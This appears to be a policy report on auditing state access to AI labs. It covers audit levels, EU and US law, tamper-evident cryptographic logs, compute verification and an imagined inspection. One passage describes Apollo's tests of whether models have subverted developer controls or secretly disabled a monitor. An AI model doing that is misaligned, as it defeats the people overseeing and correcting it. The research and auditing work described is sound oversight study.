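At **AAL-2**, the auditor gets more non-public information and considers the company as a whole. She could ask for the register and count the entries. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs, and AAL-1 as a baseline for other frontier labs.

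At **AAL-3**, the auditor makes fewer assumptions and assesses the full range of relevant systems and processes. She might check the register's accuracy by comparing it with the logs on the servers that hold user data.

AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out deception by the company about anything important, including an agreement with an agency to omit requests. Only AAL-4 would therefore support a claim that there were 30 requests and no others.

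Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they call for research and pilots to change this. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though nobody has formally rated it.

The paper proposes that auditors examine information security, including the theft of models and user data. This would cover the theft of weights by a foreign intelligence service. It would not cover a lab willingly giving its own government a copy, unless the lab had promised never to do so, in which case auditors would check that promise as one of the company's security claims.

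Some other proposals would help too. Auditors would see governance records and could read very sensitive documents on site under strict confidentiality terms. A new body would check the auditors' work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit American companies' accounts. The paper also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as defence. That could bring auditors into labs that supply the Pentagon, but they would audit the labs, not the Pentagon.

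### Starting from a claim

Shortly after the September pledges, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a proposal called *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The proposal covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Frequent visits would also help anyone studying access logs, because a lab may delete old logs.

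GovAI wants assessments to begin with three areas: how labs monitor the AI agents they use internally, which permissions and security controls apply to those agents, and how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. The second comes close to covering state access, which isn't on the list. To find out whether an AI agent can reach the model weights, an assessor has to look at how the lab controls access to them. If the same system also controls access for people, she might notice an account that belongs to no employee. She would not notice an agency that used an engineer's ordinary login.

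Apollo's work at OpenAI starts from specific claims. Its team will test whether:

- training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
- demanding tests can provoke them into subversion;
- they have attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

OpenAI would like the answer to the first three questions to be no and the answer to the fourth to be yes. If Apollo finds one transcript in which a model secretly disabled a monitor, the answer to the third question has to be yes.

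The fourth claim helps Apollo judge how much weight to give the result if the team finds no such transcript. An assessor could similarly test a claim such as "no government body has received a copy of our weights" by also asking whether the lab's logs would have recorded the copying. The four claims in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo don't include one like this.

### What the law requires

None of the November agreements gives an outsider a legal right to enter a lab. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had the legal power since August 2026 to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. If the documents aren't enough, or it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also appoint independent experts to do this, and the lab can't veto its choice. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover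 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, so it can't ask for information just because it would be interesting. The Act requires labs to document their models, assess the risks of the most capable ones, report serious incidents and protect those models against theft. It doesn't require them to keep a register of government requests. If an agency secretly copied a set of weights, the Commission could ask about it as a security failure, but it would have a harder time finding a legal basis for asking if the lab had handed them over under a contract.

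The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves national security to the member states. If the French intelligence services ran a model on their own closed network, the Commission would probably have no power under the Act to ask for the usage logs. Confidentiality rules protect much of what the Commission collects, including trade secrets and classified information.

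Europe's data protection authorities are better placed than the Commission to investigate access to users' conversations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they can demand access to personal data and to a company's premises, and investigate whether a lab unlawfully passed Europeans' data to a foreign government. An American secrecy order could force the lab to break either American or European law.

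The most concrete requirement in the United States so far is Illinois's SB 315, which provides for annual audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. A safety auditor would normally ask for the lab's safety plan and evidence that staff had followed it. She would need the register of government requests only if the plan made a promise that covered such requests, for example that nobody outside the company may receive a model without its safeguards.

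Two California bills from 2025 deal mainly with the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give labs with certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, gave auditors a right to see records of state access. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, ITPro reports. Such a lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents, but only those that bear on the case.

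Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make labs submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme and provide materials such as code, training data and weights on request. Like other pending bills, it lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027. If a later Congress revived it, the government would know far more about the labs. But the testing would itself give the state large-scale access to their systems, and someone outside the department would have to check what it did with the weights.

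On 29 September 2026 six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of the same commitment, which it describes as independent assessment of its safety controls. Under this description, the auditor checks the company's conduct but not the government's. The White House would also be poorly placed to guarantee an audit of state access, since the agencies that use and test the models answer to the president.

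### The regimes compared

The table compares what the programmes, proposals and laws offer someone looking for state access. "Probably" marks an inference from how such audits normally work.

| Regime | Who appoints the inspector | What records it reaches | Who reads the findings | Is state access in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI chooses the organisations and, at least for Transluce, approves the individuals | Selected models, training and test records, some documents and interviews | The public, after redactions; a board committee gets Transluce's full version | Not among the announced subjects |
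| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with limits on customer data and privileged information | The public, after redactions | Not among the announced subjects, and the limits could cover the main records |
| Anthropic's first-tier evaluators | Anthropic | Material for one narrow investigation | The public, if Anthropic approves | No |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | Probably the lab, from accredited auditors | Model internals, governance records, use of computing power, interviews | The public in summary; boards and sometimes regulators in full | Only theft and the lab's own security claims |
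| GovAI's embedded assessments (proposal) | Probably the lab | Monitoring of AI agents, their permissions, tests of model behaviour | The public, at least quarterly | No, but permission records could reveal some |
| White House Accord | The company | Evidence about safety controls | Left largely to the company | No |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents and the model, including source code | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Only through a duty such as security; national security use is excluded |
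| EU data protection law | National authorities | Personal data and records of how the company handles it | The authority, and the public if it publishes a decision | Yes, for the company's disclosure of Europeans' data |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Probably the lab | Probably the safety plan and evidence that staff followed it | Probably the state, and the public in part | Probably not |
| California SB 813, as introduced | The attorney general designates the certifying bodies | What a certifying body requires | Probably the certifying body and the state | No |
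| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | The Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights on request | The department and Congress | No; the testing would itself be state access |

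## Tamper-evident records and cryptographic proof of access

An auditor who reads a lab's register of government requests can't tell whether someone rewrote it the week before. If a secrecy order covers some of the entries, the law may bar the lab from showing them to her. Cryptography can help with both problems because it lets a lab or an agency publish a short number that reveals nothing about its records but lets others detect any later change to them.

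### A fingerprint for the whole log

A hash function is a calculation that turns any data, from one word to a full set of model weights, into a number of fixed length called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

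A lab could hash its whole access log every night and publish the result, but an auditor would then need the entire log to check one entry. A hash tree avoids this by combining the hashes of the entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, is left.

The table shows a log of four entries, each recording how many conversations a lab gave to an agency, and uses a toy hash function. The toy hash of an entry is the last two digits of 37 times its number of conversations, so 15 conversations give 55 (37 × 15 = 555). The combined hash of two hashes is the last two digits of the sum of 3 times the left one and 7 times the right one.

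| Step | Original log | After somebody changes 40 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: 15 conversations | 55 | 55 |
| Entry 2: 3 conversations | 11 | 11 |
| Entry 3: 40 conversations | 80 | 48 |
| Entry 4: 7 conversations | 59 | 59 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 42 | 42 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 53 | 57 |
| Root | 97 | 25 |

The lab publishes only the root, 97. If somebody later changes the third entry, an auditor who recalculates the root gets 25 and knows that the log has changed.

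The lab can also prove that the third entry was in the log without showing her the others. It gives her the entry and two hashes, 59 and 42. She hashes the entry to get 80, combines that with 59 to get 53, and combines 42 with 53 to get the published 97. In a log of a million entries, she would need only about 20 hashes.

The toy function is easy to cheat because 140 conversations have the same hash as 40. SHA-256 prevents this, but a dishonest lab could still keep two versions of its log and show each auditor a different root. If the lab has to sign its roots, two auditors who compare them will have proof of the deception. A lab can also edit entries freely until it publishes the root, which is a good reason to publish one every day instead of every six months.

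### Sealed entries

An ordinary hash doesn't hide data that outsiders can guess. If an entry is an email address, anyone can hash a list of addresses and look for a match. A commitment prevents this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox. Nobody can read or change the message inside, but whoever has the key can open the box in front of witnesses.

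A lab that receives a national security letter could hash it together with a random number and publish the hash the same day. When the secrecy order ends, the lab publishes the letter and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that it matches the one published on that date.

Publishing a list with one commitment per demand might break American law today, because it would reveal the exact number of demands, which companies may report only in bands. A lab could disguise the count by mixing in commitments for ordinary warrants or adding dummy entries, but it would probably want the government's permission first.

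### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. His friend wants to convince him that they have different colours without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would guess right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

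In surveillance, an agency could prove that the email address in its sealed request matches the one in a judge's sealed order, and the public could check the proof without learning the address. With modern versions of such proofs, the agency can publish a short piece of data that anyone can verify without any back-and-forth.

Such a proof works only for rules that someone can write as a calculation, such as a requirement that two addresses match or that a date fall within a warrant's period. It therefore can't show that an intrusion was proportionate.

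### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Suppose three courts want to publish the total number of surveillance orders they issued without disclosing their individual counts. Each court splits its count into three random-looking shares whose sum ends in the digits of that count, and sends one share to each of three servers.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court A (4 orders) | 61 | 85 | 58 |
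| Court B (7 orders) | 23 | 90 | 94 |
| Court C (2 orders) | 70 | 15 | 17 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 54 | 90 | 69 |

The servers publish their sums, and 54 + 90 + 69 = 213. The last two digits, 13, give the correct total. Even two servers that pooled their shares couldn't work out any court's number from them. This is a simple case of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs private. The method can't correct a false number entered by a court.

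### A log for British police requests

*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes VAMS, a system designed around British police requests for communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when. Police made about 750,000 such requests a year. At the time, nobody outside the police reviewed a request before the phone company answered it, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) audited the requests afterwards.

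Under VAMS, the police add an encrypted record of each request to a log that nobody can edit without detection. Only the auditor and the person whose data the police want can decrypt the record. That person finds it by combining two identifiers, one that the police use for them and one that their phone company uses.

VAMS assumes that the person checking the log knows both identifiers, which seems optimistic when the police are involved. A suspect who knew them could check the log during an investigation, so the police would probably insist on a delay.

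VAMS also lets the public check the auditor's statistics. The auditor turns each request into three partly false records. If a request was urgent, two of the three records are marked "urgent" and one is marked "not urgent". If it wasn't, the proportions are reversed. With 1,000 requests, the number of records marked "urgent" is therefore 1,000 plus the number of urgent requests. If 1,200 of the 3,000 published records are marked "urgent", 200 requests were urgent, although no single record shows whether a particular request was urgent. For combinations of traits, the method gives only estimates. In tests on a million simulated records, the error fell below 2% for the more common combinations.

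Hicks and colleagues built two prototypes on small rented servers. One handled 40 requests a second and the other 102. Both were fast enough for the police, who made about one request every nine seconds during working hours, and would be fast enough for an AI lab's register too. OpenAI counted 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, and the slower prototype could have logged them all in about 20 seconds.

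The system's designers assume that the police and the phone company do not collude. If the two did collude, "they could then simply bypass the system".

### Courts, agencies and companies on one ledger

American courts often seal surveillance orders and then forget to unseal them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed attaching a public cover sheet to each sealed order, with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, turned his idea into a public ledger to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove them. It works like this:

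1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the order and the agency's commitment, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to what it sent and a proof that it sent only what the order covered.
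4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment.

Frankle and colleagues assume that courts will follow the procedure but that agencies and companies may cheat. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor accused in 2016 of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under their design, a forged order would have had no judge's commitment behind it, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

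Even if an entry is sealed, a criminal gang in a quiet district might guess the target if it sees that the local judge has just approved surveillance. To reduce this risk, the agency can prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one.

Each proof takes up 287 bytes. Making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. To compute totals, each judge splits her number into twelve shares, one for each of twelve appeals courts, and the number stays secret as long as one of those courts protects its share. The appeals courts' part of the system added up the figures of 1,000 simulated judges in less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had passed some threshold, such as ten orders for Google data, was much slower. These tests ran on one computer with random numbers, so they show that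 the mathematics is fast enough but not that several hundred courthouses would use the system reliably.

Setting up the proofs requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could later forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the numbers together. The proofs are then safe if at least one institution is honest and destroys its part.

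Judge Smith told MIT CSAIL (2018), the researchers' laboratory, that he hoped court administrators would embrace public oversight "once this proof of concept becomes reality".

### Secret laws and open procedures

Checking that an agency obeyed the rules is harder when the rules are classified too. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), Goldwasser and Park proposed a scheme for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in which the government would prove to the public that its recorded actions are consistent with the court's secret decisions, without revealing those decisions. The scheme could run on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It has no role for the companies that hold the data, so nobody outside the government could contradict the government's entries.

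The scheme would also have missed the search filters that the court criticised in its secret ruling of March 2026, because the agencies hadn't recorded filtering as a search.

Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, object to all secret rules of this kind. Under their "openness principle", any procedure that handles the private information of people who aren't targets must be public and unclassified. Agencies may keep a procedure secret only if it is limited to public information and data about targets that they obtained with a warrant through an open procedure. By this standard, the rules for filtering Americans' messages should be public, but the names of the people under investigation should stay secret.

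Segal and colleagues tested the idea on a real case, in which the FBI collected data on about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three bank robberies. One phone had been at all three. In their version, several agencies each hold a key. Together they find the entries common to all the lists while the data is still encrypted, then decrypt only those entries. If suspiciously many entries match, any agency can stop the process by deleting its key. Matching 150,000 encrypted records took 10.5 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for an earlier version.

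The same method could limit what investigators learn from a warrant for every ChatGPT account that entered a certain prompt. They could compare the encrypted list with a list of people near the crime scene and see only the names on both. The other names stay hidden only if at least one key holder is willing to refuse to decrypt them, which may be hard for agencies that all answer to the same president.

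### The entry that nobody made

All these systems can show that nobody altered an entry, and some can show that an entry complied with a rule, but none forces anyone to make the entry. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't guarantee that a log corresponds to real events. An agency and a company that work together can post nothing, or post a false but consistent account. In the terms used earlier, a tamper-evident log stops people from rewriting S and O but can't show that together they contain everything in T.

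Web browsers solve a similar problem. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate that confirms the site's identity. Public logs built on hash trees list these certificates, and the major browsers reject any certificate that doesn't come with proof of logging, so a forger gains very little by keeping a fake certificate out of the logs.

For surveillance, Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges check the ledger whenever prosecutors present data as evidence, much as browsers check that a website's certificate has been logged. That could discourage unlogged access in criminal cases, but it would do little about intelligence work, where agencies can use what they learn without taking it to court.

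### Making access impossible without an entry

A lab could make its log more complete by routing all access to the data through the logging device. For example, it could encrypt users' conversations and lock the key inside a separate device that decrypts a conversation only after writing a log entry. A state agent who used an engineer's password to read a conversation would then leave a record, whether or not the engineer wanted to help.

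The hard part is ensuring there is only one path to the data. Labs make backups, and engineers copy data to fix faults. The model also has to process the conversation in plain text, so the chips it runs on are another path to the data.

The chips could log their own jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines this option for treaties in which rival countries check each other's AI work. The chips would use secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software would sign a certificate for every job, stating which model, code and data the chip used. If nobody could switch off secure boot, the owner could not run a job without producing a certificate.

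Existing chips don't seem secure enough for this. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

A lab's logging chips are supposed to record how a government uses its access, but the same government may have legal power over the company that designs the chips. Britain's notice to Apple shows that a state can secretly order changes to a product's security.

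Another approach is to attach simpler devices outside the chips, which inspectors could examine more easily. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes sending all of a computing cluster's traffic through a device that records commitments to it. Inspectors then pick outputs at random, and the lab must show that a permitted computation would have produced them. Rerunning the same model on the same prompt should give nearly the same answer, which leaves little room for hidden data.

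If a cluster sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day and the permitted computations account for all but 0.1% of that data, at most one gigabyte a day could be something else. At that rate, smuggling out 1.2 terabytes of weights would take more than three years. Users' conversations would be easier to get out, because they are small and may be stored in an ordinary database that isn't connected to the device.

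*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar system that existing data centres could install. The lab keeps the readable data and hands over only cryptographic commitments. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, inspectors can later demand that the lab open a random selection inside a secure environment that reports only an agreed result.

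Like random reading of an agency's files, such checks would probably catch large-scale hidden work but miss a single small disclosure.

### Accounting for a data centre's work

Inspectors can also try to account for everything that a data centre's chips do. Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions:

- Did the lab really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
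- Are there chips that the lab didn't declare?

Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work on a computer they trust and check whether the results roughly match. Once they know what the declared work was, they can test the model and data against the rules.

Inspectors can detect undeclared work on known chips by comparing the declared jobs with readings from power meters and other sensors. If a lab claims that a training run took 30 days but it should have taken 20, or if the chips used far more electricity than the declared jobs need, something else was probably running. Finding undeclared chips requires physical tracking, such as checking the location of a random sample of chips at each stage from the factory to the scrapyard.

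This method could expose a government that was secretly using a large part of a lab's data centre to train its own model. But Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they warn that smaller uses of a model could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

### What exists so far

| Part | Status | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
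| Hash trees | In wide use | Protect public logs of website certificates |
| VAMS | Two prototypes | Logged 40 and 102 test requests a second |
| Ledger for courts, agencies and companies | Prototype | Proofs and totals for simulated courts |
| Matching of encrypted lists | Prototype | Compared 150,000 records in 10.5 minutes |
| Goldwasser and Park's proofs about secret laws | Proposed | No measurements in the later papers that describe it |
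| Security features in AI chips | On sale, with known weaknesses | Supported a UK AI Security Institute pilot of confidential tests with Anthropic |
| Signed certificates for AI jobs | Limited version released | Confirms how a model was made, but not that every job has a certificate |
| Traffic devices and power accounting for AI treaties | Proposed | Many parts still unbuilt or untested in 2025 |

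The last row may change fairly soon. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that countries could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, installed special hardware and built a data centre that both sides trust. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes audit trails that are hard to falsify among the ways to check AI developers. Both are about whether labs and countries keep to agreed rules on AI, and a device built for that purpose would not necessarily record which officials read users' conversations.

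### A copy in another building

An agency could use a model without leaving a record at the lab by running a copy elsewhere. If an engineer gave it a drive with 1.2 terabytes of weights, the agency could load them onto a few dozen chips of its own. The lab's logging devices would record none of the agency's prompts, and the lab's computing work would still be fully accounted for, because the agency's use would take place entirely on its own chips.

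The log might record the copying itself if there were only one way to get the weights out. But a lab may keep many copies of a model, including versions saved during training and copies placed with cloud companies.

Sometimes the lab hands over the model deliberately, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. Even a complete and accurate log at Anthropic would record each delivery to the Pentagon but not what the Pentagon did with the model afterwards.

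Inspectors would have to find the chips that run the copy. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements begins with tracking where chips are, including by visiting them in person. But Baker and colleagues have thousands of chips in mind, far more than a few dozen, and suggest that small quantities could be exempt from tracking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic as evidence of what it did, but undeclared computers are "fully outside" its scope. A government would also be especially reluctant to let inspectors into an intelligence agency's server room.

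Baker and colleagues mention that the lab could contain the weights by keeping them encrypted so that only chips with built-in logging can decrypt them. A stolen drive would then be useless on any other machine. But the chips would have to withstand an intelligence agency that has them in its own building and all the time it needs. The lab would also have to never keep an unencrypted copy, because a government could order it to hand that over.

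If the lab supplies the copy openly, the customer can keep a tamper-evident log too. The Pentagon could publish the 32-byte root of its usage log every day, which would reveal nothing about what analysts asked if the log's entries are cryptographic commitments. An inspector with a security clearance could later confirm that nobody had edited the log after a scandal broke, though the department would still decide what went into it.

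## How an inspection of state-access records at an AI lab could work

A tamper-evident log is useful only if somebody compares it with other evidence. No country appears to have an inspector who does this for state access to AI labs. The argument for creating one has four premises:

1. State access to a lab can go beyond what the law or a contract allows.
2. The agency and the lab may both gain from keeping quiet about it.
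3. An outsider who collects her own evidence can detect some of it.
4. The benefit of inspection exceeds its cost, including the risk that inspectors leak secrets.

### Can state access exceed its authority?

The FBI asked for phone records on Post-it notes, and MI5 kept data for years that it should have deleted. A defender of the agencies could answer that no public case shows an agency exceeding its authority at an AI lab. Labs might also be harder to abuse than phone companies, since many people are watching them and some of their employees distrust the government.

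Overreach at AI labs may be rare, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence of that while nobody is checking. Some of the agencies that might approach a lab have overstepped their authority elsewhere, and they would be under the same pressure to get results. Their history shows that overreach at a lab is possible, but not how common it would be.

### Would both sides keep quiet?

Technology companies often fight governments in public. Twitter sued over the reporting bands, Apple challenged the British notice, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon. A lab also has a commercial reason to resist, because customers might leave a chatbot company they suspected of helping spies.

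However, the public hears about the demands that companies fight and rarely about the ones they accept, so lawsuits alone make companies seem more resistant than they are. Resisting can also be expensive. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists some of the US government's leverage over labs, including Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, export licences for chips and antitrust enforcement. It adds that officials may not have to ask, because companies learn to anticipate what a regulator wants. The premise is only that silence can suit both sides, which will sometimes be true for a lab with a large government contract.

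### Can an outsider find anything?

A sceptic could accept both points and still think inspection is pointless, because an agency and a lab that agree to leave an access out of their registers will presumably remove the other evidence too. The inspector would then catch only careless people, and her reports of finding nothing wrong would help the others hide what they had done.

Removing every trace of state access is difficult because a lab creates many records for reasons that have nothing to do with the government. Suppose an unrecorded copying of model weights has a 40% chance of appearing in the network records, a 30% chance of appearing in the visitor log and a 20% chance of appearing in the cloud company's bill. If these chances are independent, an inspector has a 66% chance of finding at least one trace (1 minus 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). If one administrator can edit all three records, the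 inspector's chance could fall to almost nothing. The inspector should therefore get some evidence from outside the lab, such as the cloud company's own copy of the bill.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. The inspector can publish a list of what she could not examine, but many people will remember only that the lab passed.

### Is it worth the cost?

An inspectorate could itself become a security risk. In 2024, hackers whom US officials linked to the Chinese government broke into American phone companies and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. An inspectorate that kept a list of every account agencies had asked about, at every lab, would be an even better target.

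Software could reduce this risk. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that human inspectors remember what they see, while both sides can examine a program in advance to confirm that it keeps only what the check requires. A program could compare the lab's list with the agency's inside a protected computing environment and show the inspector only the mismatches. But Harack doubts that this technology could yet withstand a serious attack by a great power, and one of the inspected parties might be a great power.

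Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspecting one lab costs $10 million a year, including an allowance for leaks. If the lab has a 2% chance each year of serious overreach, and inspection has a 30% chance of preventing it, then inspection is worthwhile if one such episode would do more than about $1.7 billion of harm ($10 million ÷ 0.006). Collecting a few conversations under an expired warrant would do far less harm than that. An agency's secret monitoring of the political opposition might do that much, although any dollar figure for it would be arguable.

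If overreach were ten times rarer, each case would have to do ten times as much harm to justify the same inspection. That is a good reason to start with the few largest labs and with cheap checks, such as reconciling records.

### The Swedish inspectorate that controls the cables

Most intelligence inspectors read files after the event. Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, known as Siun, also connects the country's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, to internet cables. The European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) describes how this works:

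1. Companies that own cables crossing the Swedish border send the traffic to agreed handover sites.
2. The FRA asks a special court for a permit. The application has to specify the "bearers", the individual channels in the cables, and the search terms or categories of search terms it wants to use.
3. The court can approve the permit for up to six months. In urgent cases the FRA can issue one itself, but it has to tell the court immediately.
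4. Siun checks the permit and gives the FRA access to the bearers it covers.

Under the first version of the law, the FRA itself would have had access to the signals at the handover sites. According to the Swedish government bill *Signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (Regeringen, 2026), Siun's role came out of a political deal in autumn 2008. The government had considered it plainly unsuitable to give the job to the cable owners.

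An FSB officer in Russia could simply start listening, but an FRA officer without a permit would need Siun, a separate body, to open the bearers. Siun can also keep its own record of which bearers it opened and when.

An AI lab could have a similar gate. A government account, or a link that lets the police download conversations, would work only after an inspector had seen the legal basis for the access and activated the account or link. This would create a third record besides the state's and the lab's. The gate would not stop an agency from using an employee's login or persuading an engineer to copy files onto a drive.

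The European Court praised Siun's powers but found a weakness in its dual role. Siun also handled complaints from people who thought the FRA had intercepted their messages, so it might have to judge an interception it had helped set up. The judges worried that this could create a "temptation to overlook an omission or misconduct". The dual role was one of three shortcomings that led them to find a violation of the right to private life. Since January 2025 a separate decision-making body has handled complaints, although it is still part of Siun.

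Siun carried out 102 inspections from 2009 to 2017 and sent the FRA 15 opinions. It never found a reason to stop an interception or order the destruction of data. Regeringen's *Integritetsskydd vid signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (2025), the government's annual report on this oversight, counts 33 reviews in 2024, of which seven concerned the FRA. They led to one comment and no order to stop an interception. Sweden's National Audit Office criticised Siun in 2015 for documenting its inspections poorly and setting no clear goals for them, which makes it harder to tell whether the FRA followed the rules or Siun was lenient.

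In a war, the FRA takes over control of the bearers and one of its own officials issues the permits. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet i krig eller krigsfara* (2026), in force since August, suspends Siun's inspections until the war or danger of war is over. The government argues in its bill that Siun needs physical access to the FRA's premises, computers and staff, which it would probably not have in wartime. The Swedish Bar Association objected that nobody had analysed how to make inspections effective once they resume. A lab inspectorate would need to solve the same problem, because a government is most likely to want extra access to AI models in an emergency.

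The same bill proposed letting the FRA collect stored signals as well as signals in transit. A chatbot company's saved conversations might count as stored signals. If the FRA obtained them without using a cable's handover site, Siun would have no access point at which to block the collection.

### Inspecting a site that has real secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member country demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another. The inspected country has no right to refuse, and inspectors can interview staff (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

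The treaty protects unrelated secrets through "managed access". The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors enter a room. It can also ask them to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. But if the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

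At an AI lab, the host could hide the names of surveillance targets and initially show only the date, size and legal basis of each handover. The inspector would then pick, say, 20 entries at random, and the lab and the agency would have to show her those in full. She would learn 20 names instead of several hundred, and neither the lab nor the agency could know in advance which files to tidy.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly visit declared chemical plants, so they have experience handling commercial secrets. But no country has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention therefore offers a detailed method, but no evidence that the method would work against a government determined to hide something.

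### An imagined inspection

This section describes a hypothetical inspection under a hypothetical law. Calder is an AI lab that rents most of its chips from a cloud company. The law gives an inspector access to Calder's records and to the corresponding records at government agencies.

She arrives with four colleagues and no advance notice. Before she opens any files, she lists every route by which the state could reach Calder's systems. She asks the lawyers, the engineers, the government sales team and the cloud company separately, and their answers add up to seven routes:

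- warrants and other legal orders;
- a contract that lets a ministry use Calder's model in the cloud;
- an agreement to test unreleased models;
- a website through which the police send urgent requests;
- the cloud company, which may receive orders of its own;
- two engineers on loan from an intelligence agency, who help to protect the weights;
- a copy of the model on a closed government network.

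Five managers from different departments sign a statement that they know of no route for state access beyond those the lab has listed. Scher suggests similar statements for checking a ban on some kinds of AI research. A signature makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody asked about other routes, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete.

The same day, the inspector copies the orders, the contracts and the list of accounts that can open users' conversations or the weights. She also takes a year of network records, the visitor log and the bills. The cloud company gives her its own records of Calder's bills, in case somebody has edited the lab's copies.

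Next, her team reconciles Calder's register with the agencies' records. Calder has 212 entries for the year, the agencies have 209, and 203 match, which leaves nine entries only in Calder's register and six only in the agencies' records. Five of the nine turn out to record the same accesses as five of the six, and had not matched because dates had been mistyped.

That leaves four entries at Calder. Three are requests that an agency withdrew before receiving anything. The fourth is a file of 1,100 conversations that an agency received but never recorded. The agencies have one entry left, for a testing session that Calder's sales team arranged and forgot to register.

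A matching entry can still be wrong, so the inspector picks 20 of the 203 entries at random and compares the files with the warrants. Two files contain several months of conversations that the warrants did not cover.

She then visits the agencies to see what happened to the data. One had a valid warrant for conversations in a fraud case but later loaded them into a search tool that hundreds of analysts use. She also reads the usage log from the closed network. Calder has no records of that use, so she can only compare the log with the agency's own authorisations.

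So far, the inspector has mostly examined documented access. To look for undocumented access, she starts with activity and accounts that should have an explanation. On one night in March, 1.3 terabytes of data left Calder's network. An engineer says it was a backup, and the inspector finds a backup of the right size and date at the destination. Three accounts belong to nobody on the payroll. Two are left over from former contractors, but the third, maint-07, can copy the model weights.

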